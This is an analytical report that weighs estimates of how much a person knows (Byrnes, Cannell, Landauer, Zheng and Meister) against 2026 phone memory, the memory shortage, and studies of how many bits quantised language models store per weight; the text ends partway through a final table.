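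Byrnes also says that an AI needs some memory for what it is doing at the moment, but probably not much, because the neocortex has only about 20 billion neurons. At one byte per neuron, that would be 20 gigabytes, twice his figure for everything a person has learned. An efficient program might not need to track every neuron, but this temporary memory could still take up as much room on a phone as the learned knowledge.

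### Kim Peek and the weaker bound

In June 2024 Byrnes added corrections to the post, the first of which concerned memory savants, people with extraordinary recall. Kim Peek supposedly memorised 9,000 to 12,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes calculated that the books would take up about 3 gigabytes if Peek's brain stored references to whole words instead of letters. But Peek also memorised phone books, which are harder to compress, and Byrnes couldn't rule out that Peek had stored detailed images of the pages. He decided that his 10-gigabyte limit was "pretty shaky" and that he was more comfortable with 100 gigabytes.

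Peek's books alone don't require such a big increase. At 1 bit per character, 12,000 books of half a million characters each come to 0.75 gigabytes. To retain that much from 40 years of reading for eight hours a day, Peek would have had to store about 14 bits per second, which is seven times Landauer's rate but less than the card champion's. Only the stored images would need much more, and Zheng and Meister consider the evidence for photographic memory weak. They argue that people who had it would win all the medals at memory contests, yet the champions manage only about 10 bits per second. The 100-gigabyte figure therefore reflects Byrnes's uncertainty more than anything Peek is known to have done.

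| Estimate | Size | Compared with a 12 GB phone |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.5 MB | 1/8,000 |
| 70 years at Landauer's 2 bits per second | 0.4 GB | 1/30 |
| A century at 10 bits per second (Zheng and Meister) | 4 GB | 1/3 |
| Byrnes, 2023 | 10 GB | 5/6 |
| Byrnes's upper bound, 2024 | 100 GB | 8 times |
| Capacity of 10¹⁴ synapses | 59 TB | 4,900 times |

Every estimate of stored information except the last fits on the phone, although 10 gigabytes would leave little room for anything else. The revised bound matters more than Byrnes acknowledges. He says it hardly changes his conclusions because he had left room for error, but 100 gigabytes is about four times the memory of the gaming card he had in mind.

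### Why a brain might have more synapses than bits

If people store at most 100 gigabytes, a brain has at least 100 synapses for each bit. With Landauer's figure, it has more than 30,000. That looks very wasteful, so anyone who accepts the low estimates has to explain what so many synapses are for.

One explanation is that the brain repeats the same circuits. The primary visual cortex must detect edges across the visual field. A program can reuse one small set of weights across the whole image, but a brain needs a separate copy of the circuit for each patch. Byrnes thinks the primary visual cortex has hundreds of thousands of copies, each learning independently. Zheng and Meister think much of the duplication is inherited, because genes specify types of neuron and the brain repeats each type across the visual field. In both accounts, a huge number of synapses holds a small amount of information.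 But Byrnes estimates that the whole visual cortex makes up only 18% of the neocortex, and he admits he has no equally tidy explanation for most of the rest.

Byrnes suggests that the same thing may happen less visibly elsewhere, because synapses compute as well as store. If 1,000 calculations use the same fact, the brain may need 1,000 synapses to hold it, while a computer can store it once and fetch it each time. A factor of 1,000 would reconcile 10¹⁴ synapses with 10¹¹ bits, but Byrnes offers it as a plausible figure, not a measurement. He thinks innate synapses would account for a further factor of less than two.

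A commenter who designs AI chips objected that a computer also needs the copies, because processors working in parallel must each have the program in their own memory. This is true of the small, fast memory inside a chip, but the copies there can be temporary. Image-recognition networks already apply the same stored weights to every part of a picture.

Noise is another possible explanation. Synapses are unreliable and neurons die, so a brain might store everything several times over. A chip wouldn't need the extra copies. Zheng and Meister doubt that this explains much. A single fibre in the optic nerve can signal the timing of an event to within a millisecond, and they find little sign that the brain keeps spare neurons. A small stroke in the visual cortex can permanently blind someone in part of the visual field, which shouldn't happen if the brain had backups. But their evidence is mostly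 about neurons, and a brain could still spread one memory over many unreliable synapses.

The remaining explanation is that extra synapses help a brain learn from little data. This explanation matters most for premise 2, because an AI that learns on a phone might need the extra capacity too.

### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who writes about brains and computer hardware, thinks the synapse count is the right guide. In *Brain Efficiency* he argues that a learning machine has to store at least the history of what it has observed. He estimates that a lifetime of sensory input, once compressed, roughly equals the capacity of the brain's synapses at 5 bits each, and thinks this is probably no coincidence. For the two to match over 70 years, the senses would have to supply about 200,000 bits per second after compression. The eyes alone can send more than that, but people can't recall anything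 close to a full record of what they have seen, so the match is weak evidence that the brain stores one.

Cannell makes a stronger argument in his reply to Byrnes, in the comments on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, because he grants that the brain's information content is probably far below 10¹⁴ bytes. He argues that a circuit that runs quickly and efficiently is never also compressed, so we can't infer how big a practical equivalent has to be from the amount of information a brain contains.

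Cannell gives the example of storing a three-dimensional scene. A small neural network can hold the whole scene, but a program has to run the entire network to find out what is at a single point, so the work grows in proportion to the network's size, N. Storing the scene in a tree or a lookup table takes far more memory, but finding a point then takes only about log N steps, or even a fixed number. In Cannell's view, the brain's language areas and a language model do mostly the same computation, but the brain uses a little of a large network at a time, while the model runs all of a compact one every time. He also calculates that a brain-sized network would need about 100 gaming graphics cards to read its weights fast enough.

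Byrnes disputes the comparison with language areas. Cannell's evidence is that activity inside language models resembles activity in the brain, but Byrnes replies that quite different networks can learn similar features, so the resemblance doesn't prove that the models and the brain work the same way.

The trade-off is real, but the best balance between memory and arithmetic depends on the machine. Cannell says that synapses take few of a brain's resources, so it makes sense for a brain to use many of them. On a phone, memory is scarcer than arithmetic. Cannell also observes that language models have become smaller and are trained for longer because graphics cards are short of memory while text is plentiful. A company that wanted to fit a general AI on a phone would make the same choice, as long as the extra arithmetic wasn't prohibitive.

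### The comparison with GPT-3

Byrnes argues that the extra arithmetic isn't ruinous. If compact storage cost a lot of arithmetic, GPT-3 should do much less thinking per operation than the brain. He assumes that the cortex does the equivalent of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that a tenth of it does the same kind of work as GPT-3, and that a thought takes 0.3 seconds:

10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3 × 10¹² FLOPs per thought

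He treats a single run through GPT-3, plus the backward calculation that training would use to adjust its weights, as roughly equivalent to one thought. He estimates that this takes 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, a tenth of what the brain uses, so GPT-3 would be more compact than the brain and need less computation.

Cannell changed two of the numbers. He estimated that GPT-3 uses about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOPs and suggested that the whole brain may do only 10¹³ FLOP/s, which gives 3 × 10¹¹ FLOPs per thought. On these figures, GPT-3 uses nearly three times as much compute as the brain. With Byrnes's figure for the brain and Cannell's for GPT-3, the brain uses nearly four times as much as GPT-3. Given how uncertain the numbers are, Cannell concluded that the two use about the same amount.

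That result supports Byrnes more than Cannell. Even with the numbers least favourable to Byrnes, compact storage needs only three times as much arithmetic and hundreds of times less memory. The weak point is the assumption that one run of GPT-3 is equivalent to a third of a second of useful human thought. GPT-3 stored a great deal of knowledge but reasoned poorly. If it takes a hundred runs of GPT-3 to match one human thought, the brain is far more efficient.

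Cannell gives another answer, which doesn't depend on the resources a thought uses. GPT-3 needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much language as a person hears or reads. He estimates that training it took 3 × 10²³ FLOPs, and that a person's language areas use 10²² or less over an upbringing. By his account, the brain behaves like a much larger model trained on much less data. Evolution would have provided plenty of synapses because an animal can add them more easily than it can add years of experience.

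### Why spare capacity helps learning

In 2024 Byrnes also corrected himself for blurring the difference between information and capacity. A model with 100 billion random weights that is then trained on a single token has enormous capacity but has learned almost nothing. He had struggled to see why a learner would benefit from so much unused space, and now offered an explanation. A small part of the brain's storage might hold what a person believes about the world, and the rest might track a vast number of other hypotheses, nearly all of them false, in case evidence for one of them slowly builds up.

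Suppose a learner has to find out which of a million possible rules is true. Once it has found the rule, it can record the answer in 20 bits. While it is still learning, it may need to keep a running score for every rule, and at one byte each the scores take 8 million bits. If it discards the scores to save space, it has to start again whenever the evidence changes. Byrnes thinks this difference in memory could explain why engineers often get better results by training a large model and then compressing it than by training a small one from the start.

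The commenter who had accused Byrnes of assuming his conclusion made a similar point from theory. Some of the mathematics of neural networks describes networks of infinite size, and the commenter took its success as a hint that excess capacity is useful in itself. Byrnes answered that people can do those calculations without infinite memory by rewriting them. The rewritten version saves memory, but the commenter replied that its computing time grows with the square of the number of training examples, which makes it useless for large amounts of data.

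A phone can avoid part of this problem, because a company can train a large model in a data centre, with as much spare capacity as it likes, and put only the compressed result on the phone. But a general AI also has to learn unfamiliar tasks after it arrives. The new knowledge would take up very little room. At Landauer's rate, a person acquires about 5 megabytes a year, and even 10 bits per second around the clock adds up to only about 40 megabytes a year. If memory is a problem, it will be because of the workspace needed for learning.

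Byrnes agrees that an AI would have to keep updating its weights while in use, so he can't dismiss the problem. He guesses that the false hypotheses matter less than 1% of the time, and that the AI could use a much smaller, compressed store of its main beliefs the rest of the time. The workspace could then be kept in slower storage, but it won't fit even in a phone's flash storage if it is anywhere near the size of the brain's synaptic capacity. After the corrections, he still gave a 75% chance that a gaming PC from 2023 could run an AI as capable as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. That is a higher standard than general AI, but the PC has more memory than a phone.

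### What each side has to assume

Byrnes has to assume that someone will find a way for a system to learn quickly with little memory. He has no design for one, and he thinks he is most likely to be badly wrong if researchers miss some principle that the brain uses and make up for it by building larger systems. He also has to assume that people are good at unfamiliar tasks because of how they learn, not because they have stored more. He acknowledges the opposite view, that people draw on a rich store of general lessons from experience, but says only that he thinks it is mostly wrong.

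Cannell has to assume that an AI on a phone must learn from about as little experience as a person does, and that only a network of roughly the brain's size can do this. The first assumption is reasonable for an assistant learning one user's job, but less so for skills that a company can send to a million phones in an update. Nobody has shown that the second assumption is true.

Cannell concedes that the brain probably contains far less than 10¹⁴ bytes of information, so neither Cannell nor Byrnes thinks a general AI needs tens of terabytes to hold what a person knows. Premise 2 is still in dispute only as a claim about learning, which experiments could test. If a model that fits in 12 gigabytes could learn an unfamiliar job in a few weeks of practice, as a new employee does, Cannell would be wrong. Byrnes would probably be wrong if only much larger models could do it, however well engineers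 compressed and trained the small ones.

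## How much memory phones and laptops have

Most estimates of how much a person knows are smaller than the working memory of a good phone. But a model can never use all of that memory, and cheaper phones have much less.

### Devices on sale in late 2026

Manufacturers usually advertise working memory as "RAM" and flash storage as "storage". Samsung's Galaxy A07 5G, a cheap phone, comes with 4, 6 or 8 GB of working memory.

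Most flagship phones now have 12 GB of working memory. Samsung (2026) lists that amount for the Galaxy S26 and S26+, and for every S26 Ultra except the version with 1 TB of flash storage, which has 16 GB. Google's Pixel 11 Pro likewise has 16 GB only in versions with at least 512 GB of flash. Apple doesn't publish the working memory of its phones, but MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro and iPhone 18 Pro Max* (2026) reports 12 GB in both models, confirmed through Apple's software for app developers. That is the same amount as the year before. Apple's *iPhone 18 Pro Technical Specifications* lists flash capacities from 256 GB to 2 TB.

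An ordinary laptop has 16 GB of memory. Some shops were selling such laptops for under $500 in the 2026 holiday season, according to *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026).

| Device | Working memory | Flash storage |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy A07 5G (budget phone) | 4, 6 or 8 GB | 64, 128 or 256 GB |
| iPhone 18 Pro | 12 GB | 256 GB to 2 TB |
| Pixel 11 Pro | 12 or 16 GB | 256 GB to 1 TB |
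| Galaxy S26 | 12 GB | 256 or 512 GB |
| Galaxy S26 Ultra | 12 or 16 GB | 256 GB to 1 TB |
| Ordinary laptop | 16 GB | typically 512 GB |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (mini-PC) | 128 GB | 1 to 4 TB |
| Gaming PC with an RTX 5090 card | 32 GB on the card | typically 1 to 2 TB |

The mini-PC's main processor and graphics processor share one pool of memory, so a model can use most of the 128 GB. Phones share memory in the same way but have far less of it. A gaming card has its own memory, and if a model is bigger than 32 GB, the rest has to be stored in the PC's main memory, which the card can access only slowly.

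Even the cheapest flagship phone has about 20 times as much flash storage as working memory. If flash were fast enough, a phone could run a model with 100 GB of weights today.

### What a model can use

The operating system needs memory all the time, and so do the screen, the camera and any open apps. Phones can close background apps to make room, but people notice when their apps keep restarting. An iPhone limits how much memory each app can use, so an outside developer's model gets less than one that Apple builds into the system.

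Besides its weights, the model needs memory for a key-value cache, a record of the text so far that it uses to generate each new token. Without the cache, it would have to process the whole text again for each token. Each layer of the network adds two lists of numbers per token, the keys and the values, so the cache grows steadily as a conversation gets longer.

Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights that Meta released in 2024, shows how much this can take. It has 32 layers, and in each one it stores 8 sets of 128 keys and 8 sets of 128 values per token. At 2 bytes per number, that makes:

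2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

A text of 8,000 tokens, or about 6,000 words, therefore needs about 1 GB of cache. At 32,000 tokens the cache takes 4.2 GB, and at the model's limit of about 131,000 tokens it would take 17 GB, more than the phone's total memory. Many newer models shrink the cache by storing its numbers less precisely or by limiting some layers to the most recent tokens.

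A rough budget for a 12 GB phone running a model of this kind might look like this:

| | GB |
|---|---|
| Working memory | 12 |
| Operating system and background services | −4 |
| Open apps | −2.5 |
| Key-value cache for 8,000 tokens | −1 |
| Space for the model's intermediate results | −0.5 |
| Left for weights | 4 |

The first two deductions are assumptions and vary from phone to phone. If the owner closed every other app, 6.5 GB would be left. At half a byte per weight, 4 GB holds 8 billion weights and 6.5 GB holds 13 billion.

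So a model can use about a third of the phone's memory. Byrnes's 10 GB estimate of human knowledge is two and a half times as large as that space. Zheng and Meister's 4 GB estimate would fill it, and Landauer's 0.4 GB would take up a tenth of it.

The other deductions stay roughly fixed, so a small change in a phone's memory makes a large difference to how much is left for the model. The same budget leaves 8 GB for weights on a 16 GB phone, twice as much as on a 12 GB phone, and nothing on an 8 GB phone. In practice, 8 GB phones can still run smaller models with smaller caches. Apple has run a model with about 3 billion weights on 8 GB iPhones since 2024. But its most powerful on-device model requires 12 GB, which rules out the standard iPhone 17, according to MacRumors' *iPhone 18 to Pack 12GB of RAM for Smarter Siri Features* (2026).

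Machines with more memory have not only more of it free for a model but also a larger share. If a laptop's operating system and browser take 7 GB, a 16 GB laptop has about 9 GB left for a model and its cache, and a 128 GB laptop has about 120 GB. A model can use nearly all of the gaming card's 32 GB, because the operating system sits mainly in the PC's own memory.

### The memory shortage of 2026

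Phones and data centres use different memory products, but the same few companies make the chips for both. As AI companies expanded, they outbid other buyers. Data-centre builders were paying premium prices and signing contracts for several years ahead, according to a GlobalData analysis reported in *RAMageddon puts pressure on smartphone prices* (Gibson, 2026). Memory makers responded by moving factory capacity and investment to the more profitable products used in data centres. By December, AI orders and supply agreements had reserved about half of the world's capacity for both DRAM and flash, according to the market research firm IDC, whose forecast Gangwar describes.

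The rise in memory prices affected cheap phones most. *Thanks, AI companies* (Rao, 2026) reports figures from the research firm Omdia showing that memory made up 59% of component costs in phones priced under $400 in the first quarter of 2026, up from 32% two quarters earlier. In phones under $100, the share was 64%. A maker can absorb an increase of about $30 on a $1,200 phone, but the same increase may eliminate its profit on a $200 phone.

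Some makers cut memory as well as raising prices. Google raised the price of the Pixel 11 range and cut the base memory of the Pro models from 16 GB to 12 GB, Gibson reports. By the budget above, that 25% cut halves the room for a model's weights. Samsung's Galaxy A17 5G comes only with 4 GB, although buyers of its predecessor could choose 6 or 8 GB, and Android Authority thinks the shortage is the likely reason. Apple kept 12 GB in its Pro phones but raised their price by $100.

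People are also buying fewer phones. Shipments fell by a record 22% in the third quarter of 2026, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Gangwar reports that IDC forecasts shipments of 953 million phones in 2027, down from 1.27 billion in 2025. Phones priced below $200 are forecast to fall much faster, from 533 million to about 180 million, which would cut their market share from 42% to 19%. As a result, the average new phone could have more memory in 2027 even if no single model gains any. That wouldn't mean the phones people use had more memory, because many of those priced out will keep an older phone.

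The expected end of the shortage keeps moving later. In December 2025, IDC's *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025) warned that the effects could last well into 2027. In August 2026, *Samsung warns RAM-pocalypse could last until 2028* (Amir, 2026) reported the company's warning that the shortage could last until 2028, and by October Gibson reported that Samsung expected tight supply through that year. In November, *Memory price surge hits smartphones, cutting 2026 mobile SoC shipments nearly 20%* (Wang, 2026) reported projections that prices would keep rising through 2027. In December, IDC expected relief only in the second half of 2028.

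IDC, which doesn't sell memory, is only slightly more hopeful than Samsung. Buyers might discount Samsung's warnings because it profits from high memory prices. New factories won't help phone makers soon. Micron, an American memory maker, doesn't expect its first factory in New York to start production until 2030. Both IDC and GlobalData think much of the new capacity will go to AI customers.

### Fifteen years of phone memory

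Over a longer period, phone memory has grown 24-fold, but growth has slowed. Apple's iPhone 4S had 512 MB in 2011, the iPhone XS had 4 GB in 2018, and the iPhone 18 Pro has 12 GB. Over those 15 years, memory doubled every 3.3 years on average. The doubling time was 2.3 years for the first seven years and about 5 years for the eight years since.

Memory growth slowed even more in Samsung's best phones. The Galaxy S II had 1 GB in 2011, and by 2020 the Galaxy S20 Ultra came with 12 or 16 GB. Six years later, the S26 Ultra offers the same choice. The shortage can explain only the last year of this plateau, since memory was cheap for part of the time before that. Samsung apparently saw little reason to add more, because few things people did with their phones needed it.

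If growth continues at a steady rate, the time it takes to reach a target is:

years = log₂(target / current) × doubling time

Two of the earlier estimates make useful targets: Byrnes's upper bound of 100 GB and the synapses' capacity of 59 TB. Memory would have to double 3.1 times to grow from 12 GB to 100 GB, and 12.3 times to reach 59 TB. The table uses the iPhone's early growth as the fast rate and its recent growth as the slow one, and counts from the end of 2026.

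| | Doubling every 2.3 years | Doubling every 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 GB phone reaches 100 GB | 2034 | 2042 |
| 12 GB phone reaches 59 TB | 2055 | 2088 |
| 128 GB mini-PC reaches 59 TB | 2047 | 2071 |

If phones gain no memory until the shortage ends in late 2028, all the dates for phones move two years later. The mini-PC already exceeds the first target, so if Byrnes's upper bound is right, people can already buy a computer with enough memory for general AI.

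### Why the dates could be badly wrong

The formula assumes that whatever drove the growth will continue, and the main driver was the falling cost of DRAM. According to AI Impacts, which has tracked that cost back to the 1950s, the price per gigabyte fell about tenfold every five years for half a century, halving every year and a half. After 2010, the decline slowed to a rate at which a tenfold drop would take roughly 14 years and a halving more than four, which is close to the time phone memory has taken to double.

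The slowdown is partly due to physical limits. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and if the capacitor is too small, the chip can't read the charge reliably. Flash makers got around a similar problem by building upwards, with hundreds of layers of memory cells on one chip. Memory companies are trying to do the same with DRAM. If they succeed, the cost per bit could start falling quickly again, and progress might be faster than even the fast column in the table shows.

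Data centres already buy a different kind of stacked memory, in which several finished DRAM chips sit on top of one another. This fits more memory into a small space and makes it faster to access, but the factory still has to make every chip in the stack, so the cost per bit doesn't fall. A phone maker could use stacks to fit 100 GB into a handset, but the buyer would pay for all of it, and the battery would have to power its constant refreshing.

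Phone memory cost very roughly $3 a gigabyte before the shortage. At that price, 100 GB would cost $300, and some people would pay that on top of the price of a flagship if it gave them something they wanted. A maker with a good enough reason could therefore jump to 100 GB without waiting for three doublings. At the same price, 59 TB would cost $177,000. For that to fall to $300, the cost per gigabyte would have to drop by a factor of 590, which would take about 14 years at the old rate and nearly 40 at the newer one.

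Demand is the hardest part to predict, because AI both raises and lowers it. Data centres are making memory too expensive for phones, but models that run on the phone give buyers their first good reason in years to want more of it. Apple's best on-device model requires 12 GB, which may already be raising demand. MacRumors reports that KB Securities, a South Korean broker, expects the standard iPhone 18 to have 12 GB so that it can run that model, even though memory now costs far more than when Apple put 8 GB in the iPhone 17.

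## How much a model can store in each weight

A 12 GB phone has about 4 GB free for a model's weights. The amount of knowledge that fits in that space depends on the number of weights and how much the model can learn per weight. Engineers can fit more weights only by storing each one less precisely, which reduces how much knowledge each can hold.

### How quantisation works

Training usually produces weights of 16 bits each, which is more precision than a finished model needs. Quantisation means storing them in fewer bits. Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues (2026), in *1-Bit Wonder*, describe the usual procedure, which handles the weights in blocks of, for example, 64:

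1. Scale. Take the largest weight in the block, ignoring its sign, and divide it by the largest whole number the format allows. In 4 bits the whole numbers run from −7 to 7, so if the largest weight is 0.70, the scale is 0.10.
2. Round. Divide every weight by the scale and round to the nearest whole number. A weight of 0.31 becomes 3, and −0.12 becomes −1.
3. Store. Keep the whole numbers and one 16-bit copy of the scale. When the model runs, the processor multiplies them together again, so 0.31 comes back as 0.30 and −0.12 as −0.10.

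The scale adds 16/64 = 0.25 bits per weight, so a "4-bit" model really uses 4.25. Leaving that aside, the size of a model is:

bytes = weights × bits per weight / 8

| Weights | At 16 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | 2 GB |
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB | 5 GB |

None of these models fits in 4 GB at 16 bits per weight, but at 2 bits even the largest would fit if the phone's owner closed some apps.

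Anyone can round the weights of a finished model in a few hours. Quantisation-aware training instead rounds the weights during training. At each step, the model makes its predictions with rounded weights, but the training program corrects full-precision copies. Corrections too small to change a rounded weight add up in these copies until the weight rounds to the next value. The model learns to work with its rounding errors, but its maker has to pay for the extra training.

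### What rounding after training costs

In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran more than 800 evaluations of models whose weights were rounded after training, and measured how much of its score above chance each model kept. The table shows their results for Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, rounded with a popular method called GPTQ.

| Weights | Kept at 4 bits | Kept at 3 bits | Kept at 2 bits |
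|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 71% | 31% | 6% |
| 4 billion | 95% | 72% | 3% |
| 8 billion | 96% | 81% | 2% |
| 14 billion | 98% | 88% | 8% |

Small models, the kind that fit on phones, lose accuracy first as the number of bits per weight falls. Scores on knowledge and reasoning also drop before scores on common sense. At 3 bits, the 8-billion-weight model kept 90% of its common-sense score but only 77% of its scores on knowledge and reasoning. The rounding method matters a great deal at this precision. The same model kept 38% of its overall score with plain rounding and 91% with the best of the four methods. At 2 bits, models of every size fail regardless of the rounding method.

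Storing weights in fewer bits harms long reasoning even more. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write out their working before they answer. At 16 bits per weight, a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model solved 23 of 30 problems from AIME, a difficult maths contest. At 3 bits, with a method called AWQ, it solved 6, although its average on three general tests fell by only about 3 points. The 3-bit model also wrote nearly four times as much before answering, often repeating itself. At 4 bits, the better methods kept the accuracy but made the output 5 to 12% longer, which can cancel out the time saved by smaller weights. In one test, the 4-bit model took 292 seconds and the 16-bit model took 285.

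A likely explanation, from *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026), is that small errors accumulate over a long chain of reasoning. A final score can miss some of the damage. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a 4-bit coding agent can keep the same score while taking different steps and failing in different ways.

### Training at 2 bits and below

Training a model with the rounding in place, called quantisation-aware training, makes the limit much lower. Apple (2025) trained its 3-billion-weight phone model this way at 2 bits per weight, except for the table that turns tokens into numbers, which uses 4. It then trained small sets of extra weights to recover some of the lost quality. The compressed model scored about 4.6% lower than the uncompressed one on MGSM, a test of school maths problems in several languages, and 1.5% higher on MMLU, a test of multiple-choice exam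 questions. Apple used quantisation-aware training again for the models it announced in June 2026.

BitNet, a design from Microsoft researchers, allows each weight only three values: −1, 0 and 1. Storing one of three values takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits, and models that do this are called ternary. In April 2026, PrismML released a ternary model with 8 billion weights that takes up 1.75 GB, down from 16.4 GB at 16 bits per weight. The 1-bit version takes up 1.28 GB and averages 70.5 across six test categories, according to PrismML's *Bonsai-8B-mlx-1bit*, about 5 points below the ternary version. The company has also fit a model with 27 billion weights into 3.9 GB at 1 bit per weight, and PrismML's *Ternary Bonsai 27B gguf* lists the iPhone 17 Pro Max as a phone that can hold it. *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) lists several other ternary models, including Maple,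 which has 20 billion weights and would need about 4 GB.

So a phone maker can choose between fewer precise weights and more crude ones. Maskey and colleagues trained models of up to 3.9 billion weights at different precisions and fitted a formula for how many full-precision weights a model of N weights is worth, if each has P bits:

effective weights = N × (1 − e^(−P/3.3))

A weight of 4.25 bits counts as 0.72 of a full-precision weight, and one of 1.25 bits as 0.31. But 4 GB holds either 7.5 billion weights at 4.25 bits or 25.6 billion at 1.25 bits, which amount to 5.4 billion and 8 billion effective weights. By this formula, the least precise weights make the best use of memory. An earlier scaling law, published by Tanishq Kumar and colleagues in 2025, put the best precision at about 6 bits. Maskey and colleagues suspect that low precision looked worse in studies of this kind partly because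 they left out techniques such as giving each block of weights its own scale.

They then tested the prediction with three larger models, each taking up about 7.8 GB and trained on the same 150 billion tokens.

| Test | 4 billion weights, 16-bit | 12 billion, 4-bit | 31 billion, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 33.2 | 50.9 | 51.6 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 27.9 | 48.5 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval Instruct (coding) | 26.2 | 36.0 | 42.7 |

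Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 is clearly worth it, but going from 4 to 1 helps with coding, makes almost no difference to exam questions and slightly hurts maths. The 1-bit model also has 2.6 times as many weights as the 4-bit one, so training it took about 2.6 times as much arithmetic. And 150 billion tokens is very little training data compared with the 15 trillion Meta used for its 8-billion-weight Llama 3. Nobody has shown that a 1-bit model would keep its lead after training on that much data.

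### Two bits of fact per weight

Nobody knows how much information ordinary training text contains, so test scores can't be used to work out how many bits a model has stored. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, solved this by inventing up to 10 million people. They gave each person a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and gender, picked at random from lists of known length. Choosing one of 300 universities takes log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits, and a whole profile takes 47.6 bits, plus a few for the name. They used a program to turn the profiles into short biographies with varied wording, then trained language models with a million to half a billion weights from scratch on the biographies.

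They used each model's predictions to calculate how much it had learned. If a model gives someone's true university a probability of 1 in 300, it has learned nothing about it. If it is certain, it has learned all 8.2 bits, and if the probability is one half, it has learned 7.2. Adding up the bits for all the people and dividing by the number of weights gives the bits per weight.

At every size, the best models stored about 2 bits per weight, and no model stored more than 2.3. Changing a model's depth, width or internal design made little difference. After more training on questions about half the people, the models could use what they had learned to answer questions about the other half.

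The model needed 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in different words, to store 2 bits per weight. With 100 exposures, it stored 1 bit. Irrelevant text reduced storage more. When seven-eighths of the training text described other people, too many for the model to learn, it learned a twentieth as much from 100 exposures to each useful biography. Adding a marker at the start of each useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two. A company can therefore get more knowledge into a phone by cleaning and labelling its training text as well as by adding memory.

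Rounding the finished models' weights to 8 bits barely reduced how much they stored, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that good 4-bit models might need training with the rounding in place. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested this in *Linger and Lose*, using the same kind of biographies and models of up to about 50 million weights. With the best training schedule they tested for each precision, their 25-million-weight models stored 1.7 bits per weight with 8-bit weights, 1.2 with 4-bit weights, 0.9 with 3-bit weights and 0.4 with ternary weights. When they rounded finished models instead, they found hardly any facts left at 4 bits and none at 3.

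On the usual schedule, which gradually shrinks the training corrections, the ternary models learned many facts and then appeared to lose most of them. The largest ended with 6% as much knowledge as its 16-bit counterpart. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced the collapse to the month of birth, which no model learned to predict and for which the output weights grew out of control. Shrinking the corrections only in the last tenth of training raised the figure to about a quarter. They don't settle how much knowledge was actually lost, because the collapsed models' other predictions hadn't changed. The ternary figure may therefore improve with better training.

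3-bit and 4-bit weights hold the most facts per byte of memory, and ternary weights hold slightly fewer. Maskey and colleagues found 1 bit best overall, but they measured general prediction and mostly skills such as coding, and their models had seen few facts as many as a thousand times. A company that wanted a knowledgeable phone model would probably choose 3 or 4 bits, while one that cared more about coding might choose fewer.

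### Why other experiments give different figures

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 20 million weights on random strings, which a model can only memorise. Each string had 64 tokens, picked from 2,048 possible tokens, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As they added more strings, the amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision stored nothing.

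When trained on ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. As the amount of text grew further, they memorised less of each passage and got better at predicting text they hadn't seen. The figure of 3.6 bits per weight is therefore a limit on memorisation, and a useful model uses much of its capacity for general patterns.

Longer training doesn't seem to explain why this figure is nearly twice Allen-Zhu and Li's. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained models for up to 40,000 exposures per fact and still got only 2.04 to 2.19 bits per weight on their larger datasets. (A transformer is the type of network that nearly all language models use.) Their facts were random triples of the form "Paris, capital of, France", and they searched for the narrowest network that could recall every one.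 This test is stricter than Morris and colleagues', which gives credit for partial knowledge. But Allen-Zhu and Li also gave partial credit, so the kind of data probably matters too. No experiment has yet separated these causes.

Basareh and colleagues also report that the number of facts a network can hold grows exponentially with its width, but this exponential gain disappears when they count every weight, including those in the embedding table. Their largest dataset had 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits, and the layers of the network that learned it had only 4,617 weights. Those layers can't hold all the information, because they would need to store about 150 bits per weight, and each weight is a number of only 16 or 32 bits. The rest is in the embedding table, which has a row of weights for every person, place or thing in the data. The table contained 99% of the network's weights, and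 it has to grow with the number of facts.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained models on a table of 10 million real companies and on Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts. They counted how many facts a model could learn with at least 95% recalled exactly. This number grew in proportion to the model's size. By extrapolation, a model would need a trillion weights, not counting the embedding table, and 100 passes through the data to learn all of Wikidata, which is about 67 weights per fact. Picking one of 100 million possible answers takes only 27 bits, so their models probably stored well under 1 bit per weight. One reason is the short training, since capacity on the company data kept rising until about 1,000 passes.

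Lu and colleagues also found that models waste room. A model that had to learn a fact in both directions, from company to director and from director to company, needed as much room as for two unrelated facts. Basareh and colleagues saw the same with their symmetric facts when they tuned only two training settings. With more thorough tuning, the networks learned to use the symmetry and needed less room. Some of the waste therefore comes from how people train models.

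### What 8 GB can hold

A 16 GB phone has 8 GB of space for weights, or 64 billion bits. The table multiplies the number of weights that fit in that space by the bits of learned information each can hold.

| Basis | Weights in 8 GB (billions) | Bits learned per weight | Knowledge (billions of bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 8-bit, 1,000 exposures | 8 | 2 | 16 |
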